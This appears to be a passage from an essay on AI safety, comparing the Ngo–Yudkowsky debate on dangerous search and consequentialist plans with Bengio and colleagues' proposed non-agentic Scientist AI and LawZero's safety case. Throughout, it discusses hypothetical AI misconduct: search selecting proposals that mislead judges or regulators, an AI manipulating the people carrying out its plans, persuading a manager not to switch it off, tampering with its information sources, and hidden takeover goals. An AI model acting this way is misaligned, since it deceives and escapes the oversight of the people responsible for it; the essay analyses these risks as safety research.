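Another objection is that the argument gives too much weight to experiments. Ash never uses a result to choose another experiment, but it still searches for ideas that score well. Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of problem in similarly broad terms, as finding an input that leads to a high-scoring result. If Ash's judge scores each drug by its predicted effect on patients, Ash chooses drugs for their predicted consequences, which is consequentialist planning by Arbital's definition.

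This objection refutes any claim that generate-and-rank search is safe just because it doesn't adapt. The effect of the search depends on what the judge rewards. Suppose Ash's director scores 1,000 proposals, and one of them exaggerates its evidence in a way the director tends to miss. The search may select that proposal even if nobody intended to deceive the director. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to raise this problem, and Yudkowsky argued that selecting plans people will approve is a search for ways to make them approve.

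A larger search is more likely to find a proposal that exploits weaknesses in the judge, and a generator that can produce original science may also find new ways to persuade the judge.

However, if every selective search counts as consequentialist, the consequentialism thesis becomes much easier to satisfy. It would be true of both Ash and Birch, and would no longer distinguish a ranked list of drugs from an agent that works around obstacles for months. If someone cancels Ash's third experiment, the list stays the same. Ngo said Yudkowsky's claims relied too heavily on one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky replied that someone who didn't understand an abstraction might feel that way about it.

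### Danger in the plan itself

Yudkowsky also argued that a plan can be dangerous no matter how someone finds it. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind or motives and outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. If instructions for killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it might output those instructions. The danger would come from the strength of the search and from facts about the world.

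Soares gave the example of a start-up plan that would succeed in almost any circumstances. To be that reliable, the plan would need good responses to competitors, perhaps including ways to find and exploit their psychological weaknesses. Those instructions would be dangerous whether they came from an agent, a ranked list or a time machine.

The name of a drug isn't this kind of plan, because it includes no responses to obstacles. A ten-year research programme designed to survive budget cuts, rival laboratories and hostile regulators would be much closer to one. Misleading the regulators would be one way to make the programme more likely to succeed, and a judge that scored only the chance of success would reward that.

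One of Ngo's replies was that using consequentialist reasoning to answer a question is different from using it to pursue a goal. An AI could describe the best way to reach a goal in a hypothetical situation without trying to reach that goal. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and might be somewhat safer. But he called it "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind of system, because it would produce a plan for the real world if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation.

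Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its thinking on the scientific problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be enough to kill everyone if the AI were designing advanced nanotechnology.

Ngo also suggested letting the AI output only a short, general plan. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how hard the plan was to find. A trivial program could safely print an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, but the instruction wouldn't help anyone do it.

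Part of this disagreement is about how capable the AI would be. Ngo was thinking mainly of systems a little better than people at research, while Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would require a much more capable system. The argument about dangerous plans is weakest when the AI makes a short recommendation that people can understand and test, as with an existing drug, and much stronger when it produces a complex design that works because of details nobody else understands.

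### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI that would help choose experiments without being an agent. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. Their Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions.

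It would have two main parts. A world model would propose theories of cause and effect and give each one a probability given the data. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and output the probability that the answer is correct, keeping no memory between questions.

In research, the Scientist AI would suggest experiments that should help to distinguish between the leading theories. People would run or simulate them and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. Because there are too many possible experiments to check one by one, Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network on simulated examples:

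1. Sample a possible experiment ξ.
2. Sample a relevant theory θ according to its current probability.
3. Sample a result y that would be likely if the theory were true.

The score for each example is

log₂ [p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ)]

which compares how likely the result is under that theory with how likely it is overall. In Birch's imaging test, two explanations are equally likely and the image is right 90% of the time. A correct image scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, and a wrong one scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is the test's expected information gain.

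One network would learn to estimate this average from a description of an experiment. A second would be a generative flow network, which produces options with probabilities proportional to their scores. It would use the estimates to learn to propose experiments, and would propose informative ones more often.

This favours high scores less strongly than always taking the maximum, but strict proportionality could be very inefficient. If one experiment offered 1 bit and a million others offered 0.001 bits each, the network would choose the best one only about once in a thousand tries. Developers could make the network favour high scores more strongly, but that would bring it closer to an ordinary optimiser.

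Under this scheme, the Scientist AI would use earlier results to choose which experiments to propose, but it would score each proposal only by what the next experiment is expected to reveal. This would be greedy adaptive planning, and people would decide whether to follow the AI's suggestions.

### Whether seeking information is a goal about the world

The network that proposes experiments is the hardest part of the design to describe as free of goals. It favours real actions that are predicted to reduce uncertainty, which fits Arbital's definition of consequentialism. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the network would learn entirely from simulated results, so training would never reward it for changing anything in a real laboratory.

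How much this preference matters depends on the question. If the question is whether a drug blocks an enzyme, an experiment can reveal the answer but can't change it. If the question is how many of Birch's mice will be alive next month, someone could remove all uncertainty by killing them. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable.

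They also warn that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the AI reason about a hypothetical world that its computations can't affect.

Greedy choice could provide some further protection. Buying more microscopes, obtaining a larger budget or persuading a manager not to switch the system off would reveal nothing directly about a disease, so a greedy program would give these steps no value. A program with lookahead might value them for the experiments they made possible. However, a greedy program would also neglect useful preparation, such as making Birch's glowing cells, for the same reason. A laboratory could try to allow some useful preparation and keep some of the protection by limiting lookahead to an approved list of procedures, though this would restrict what the AI could invent.

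Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A scaffold could repeatedly query it about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers and include the new observations in the next query. Arbital raises the same problem for question-answering AIs, because many proposals for using them have people ask for plans and then execute them. In the research cycle for Scientist AI, results also go back to the system, but the queries are for informative experiments instead of steps towards some other goal. Another copy of the AI would check the proposed experiments for harm.

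Arbital also suggests that an AI might need consequentialist planning just to decide what to think about. The Scientist AI would do something like this on difficult questions by looking for short explanations that greatly reduce its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that hidden goals wouldn't develop in this process. The world model would favour simple theories, so a theory that needed 10 extra bits to describe a hidden goal would start out 1,024 times less likely. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the AI needed for accurate predictions. They say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

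LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the proposal. LawZero is a nonprofit whose research team Bengio leads. The central condition is "consequence invariance", meaning that training never rewards the AI for the real-world effects of its answers. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and the team argues that training is extremely unlikely to produce this under stated conditions. The safety case doesn't show how well such an AI would do science.

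LawZero would have separate code that people could inspect carry out actions such as searches and tool use, and a guardrail would withhold answers that seemed too risky. This challenges premise 5 by moving some of the control out of the AI. But in the 2025 design a neural network still proposes the experiments, so people could learn from the code what the system did with a proposal, but not why the network made it.
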